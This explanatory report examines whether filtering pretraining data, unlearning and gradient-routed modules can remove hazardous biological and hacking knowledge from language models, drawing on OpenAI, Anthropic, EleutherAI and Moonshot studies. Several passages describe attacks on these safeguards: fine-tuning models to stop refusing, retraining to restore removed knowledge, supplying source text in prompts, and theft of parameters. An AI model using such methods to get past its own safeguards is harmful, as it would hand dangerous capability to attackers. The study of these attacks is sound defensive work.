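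OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the filtering focused on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

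Halving gpt-oss's biology data had little visible effect. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. They trained both to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They added that if more biology data makes so little difference, an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it.

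This result is mostly evidence about halving. If a hundred reviews name the murderer in a detective novel, a model trained on only fifty of them will still learn the name. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the CBRN filters, because o4-mini may have had similar ones.

Outsiders can't settle the question from what the companies have published. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the developers that had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged the result. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She said they stay quiet for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright.

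### Anthropic measures the effect of a filter

Anthropic published a measurement of this kind in August 2025, using models it had trained for the purpose. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes how the company scored every document in a pretraining dataset for harmful CBRN content, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. It trained a second model on the same number of unfiltered documents. One of the researchers was Anjali Gopal, who had worked on the Llama 2 exercise and on WMDP.

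The team tried six ways of scoring documents. The one that needed the least compute counted the names of dangerous things. Another flagged any document that a model trained on harmful text predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge documents against written rules, and trained a much smaller model to do the same.

The team had no documents already known to be harmful or harmless, so it had Claude write some to compare the methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at sorting them, with an F1 score of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. The small model scored 0.94 and became the main filter.

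Chen and colleagues then had Claude double-check what the small model had flagged, but the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without any filtering. They suspected this was because real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer that tests its filter only on artificial examples could therefore believe it has removed knowledge that its model still learns.

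With the small model alone as the filter, accuracy on WMDP's questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing would score 25%, so Anthropic counted only the part of the score above that:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

The reduction is too large to be noise, but two thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 12% after a correction for guessing, and the filtered model scored about 8%. RMU had lowered the score of Yi-34B, which started much higher, almost to chance.

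The filter did not significantly reduce scores on general knowledge, computer code or prose, and results in mathematics were noisy. Scores in chemistry and biology were the first to fall when the team set the filter to remove more. Anthropic could therefore have removed more hazardous knowledge, but the model would have become less and less useful to students and researchers in those subjects.

Chen and colleagues left open whether someone could restore the missing knowledge by retraining the model. They also did not say whether Anthropic would filter the data for Claude this way.

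### A model that never learned the subject

*Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is the main test of the 2023 claim by Soice and colleagues that a model can't reveal or reason with information it lacks. It also examines whether retraining can easily give a model knowledge it never had, a question the dispute over Llama 2 had left open.

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages. The first used a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from the 24,453 biology papers Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the dataset. In the second stage, a classifier screened the remaining documents for removal. The filter used less than 1% of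 the computing needed to train a model, so the extra computing is not a serious objection to this kind of filtering.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the list of terms had flagged, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main part of the training data. Soice and colleagues had hoped to remove under 1% of PubMed. The collections differ, but the higher figure shows how much a cautious filter can remove. In the final phase of training, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the list had flagged.

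Measuring what the models had learned was difficult, because a test-taker who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and the unfiltered model scored only a little over 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, which is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge.

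The filtered models showed no apparent loss outside biology. But the researchers left virology out of their tests of harmless knowledge because it overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. Virology was also the subject RMU had damaged most. The study therefore doesn't show whether a nursing student with questions about viruses would be better off with a filtered model than with an unlearned one.

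### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by retraining them on the collected biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted retraining for more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

One of those methods was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company that adapts such a model to its own harmless documents could undo the protection by accident. The same retraining did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

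Later work has largely confirmed Li and colleagues' suspicion that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes Anthropic's research with the company AE Studio, reports that an unlearning method again only suppressed the knowledge, and a little retraining brought it back. Unlearning after pretraining seems to leave the knowledge in the model, where retraining can recover it, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn it for the first time.

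Acquiring it may not be very difficult. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two chips. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that would cost $136, less than the $200 it cost to make the copy of Llama 2 that did not refuse.

They expected getting good training data to be the main obstacle, and pointed out that WMDP had cost over $200,000 to develop. That comparison probably overstates the difficulty, because much of the money must have gone into writing and checking questions, whereas the papers the model was meant to forget came from PubMed, which anyone can search. Truly dangerous information would be harder to collect, but the study did not test how much of it an attacker would need.

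The team also tried to strengthen the protection by adding false documents about the subject to the training data. This didn't help and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspected that the false documents had made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

Filtering pretraining data seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. In earlier experiments, other researchers removed toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from many kinds of text, while precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents. If they are right, those experiments were a poor guide to how well filtering could remove knowledge about weapons.

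All of these models were small. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests whether models can be kept from learning medicine by filtering individual words and pieces of words out of the training data, instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering slowed the learning of medicine so much that making up for it would take about 7,000 times as much computing. The effect was smaller in smaller models. This is encouraging, but larger models are also better at working out missing knowledge from what they do know.

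### Open-book questions

The filtered models still answered questions about biology papers well when given the papers' abstracts, which was a clear weakness. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts, and asked each question with and without the abstract.

The 2023 claim was therefore half right. A model that never learned the information can't recite it, but can still reason with it once someone supplies it. Circuit breaking helped because it made models worse at answering questions about the information even when the prompt contained the answer, so O'Brien and colleagues recommended combining the two methods. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and gave it the relevant text.

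O'Brien and colleagues noted that a model probably adds little when harmful information is easy to find with a search tool, because people can also find it without the model. This reasoning applies to finding information, but not to every later step in using it. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people who had only the internet. A model that explains and combines papers may be useful even to someone who could have found all of them alone.

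### Why hosted models keep their other safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use CBRN weapons (quoted by O'Brien and colleagues). The safeguards consist of classifiers, monitoring, access controls and stronger security for the model's parameters. They limit what people can get out of the model, and Anthropic would need them whether or not it had filtered some of the training data.

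OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push the new model over it, so it switched on the safeguards as a precaution.

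ChatGPT agent illustrates why removing hazardous knowledge does less for a hosted model with web search. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough search of the literature, including some whose answers appeared in only one publication. ChatGPT agent answered four, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had averaged 1.5. The test was small, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the newer model. But on 15 hard, more general virology questions, also chosen because o3 usually failed them, ChatGPT agent did no better than o3. The improvement on the first set therefore probably came from searching rather than from knowing more.

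Deleting that single publication from the training data would not have stopped ChatGPT agent from finding it. SecureBio's virologists also noticed that the model was better than its predecessors at citing obscure papers correctly. In 2023 Amodei had told senators that the scarcity of such knowledge helped protect people from attacks. A model that searches well makes such knowledge less scarce, even if it has memorised none of it.

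OpenAI blocks ChatGPT agent from some websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. This filters what the agent can find, but the blocklist is unlikely to include scientific journals, and blocking them would make the product useless to biologists. A classifier that checks the final answer can stop dangerous help whether the information came from the model's training or from a search.

The model's mistakes still offered some protection. Seven specialists spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, most of all for graduate students and others with laboratory experience. But they also found wrong details that could set even fairly experienced people back by months.

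Improvements in models' reasoning also weaken the case for removal. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that a system trained to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives too. On this view, every leading model will eventually have dangerous knowledge or be able to infer it, and the important question is whether it will provide that knowledge to a terrorist.

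Removing hazardous knowledge from a model can still protect facts that the model can't infer. A good mechanic who has never seen the manual for a rare motorcycle can work out roughly how to set the ignition timing from what she knows about engines, but she can't deduce that the factory changed one bolt halfway through production. Similarly, a model can infer general techniques in biology more easily than the surprising results of particular experiments. As models get better at reasoning, removal will protect less of the knowledge that falls between these two kinds.

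Anthropic's June 2026 warning about Mythos 5 suggests that the company did not think it could rely on the model lacking hazardous knowledge, whatever it had removed from the training data.

Removal would still be useful for a hosted model in some situations. It would limit the damage from a jailbreak that no classifier catches, at least when the model can't search. It would also help if someone stole the parameters, since the thief would have the model without its classifiers.

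### Knowledge that can be switched off

A developer that filters its data and also wants a version of its model for approved virologists has to pretrain a second model, which would be extremely expensive for a leading company. Li and colleagues had proposed offering different versions to the public and to approved users, and Anthropic and AE Studio have developed a cheaper way to do this.

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) adds a separate group of artificial neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on ordinary text changes the model in the usual way. When it trains on a virology paper, the model can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but only the virology module changes. The virology knowledge therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete or keep.

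The researchers used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The module for each subject could be kept or deleted, so a single training run produced 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A developer would have to pretrain 16 models to get the same choice by filtering. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining.

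The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone in a laboratory. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is "not sure it ever will". It also acknowledged that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them. Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about chemistry in 2024.

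### The stronger case in open models

OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that once it has published a model's parameters, it can't add safeguards or revoke access. The developer's classifiers and monitoring don't come with the parameters, but if the model lacks hazardous knowledge, every downloaded copy lacks it too.

Web search is a problem for open models too, because anyone who runs one can connect it to a search tool with no company monitoring its use. The case for removing hazardous knowledge is stronger for open models mainly because the alternatives are much weaker.

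Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues trained the larger model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at biology, using web search and OpenAI's own training methods. This was a much more realistic test than the one for GPT-4, which left out custom fine-tuning. The retrained model scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 below its High threshold. On most tests, another open model already did about as well as gpt-oss before the extra training. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the existing danger.

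This justification depends on what other companies have already released, and Anthropic's 2023 policy had ruled out a similar argument. But the comparison does matter in practice, because withholding a model protects nobody from an equally capable one that is already public.

Moonshot applied the idea of removal to hacking when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It said it had removed cyberattack material so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had grown unintentionally during training. Moonshot traced this to security content in the data for a late stage of training and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

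Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%. The cuts therefore offset only a small part of the improvement over Kimi K3.

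If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the uncut model would succeed on about 54% of attempts and the released model on about 43%, so the released model would need five attempts instead of three to reach the same overall rate. But some tasks may be beyond the released model however often it tries, so the cuts may protect some software completely and other software hardly at all.

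Moonshot's method was also milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Knowledge of hacking is probably harder to remove than knowledge of virology anyway, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. The released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and a model that good at programming can work out a lot about breaking programs.

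Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro matches or approaches the strongest closed models on tests of coding, agent work and knowledge. If so, the company produced a competitive model despite cutting the hacking material, which should make it easier for other developers to cut such material too.

The cuts won't protect people much unless other developers of open models make them too, because an attacker can choose among all the open models. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, and K3.1 Pro would have beaten it by almost five points without the cuts. Moonshot kept its promise not to extend what open models can do by making them, but someone looking for a hacking assistant could download DeepSeek's model instead.
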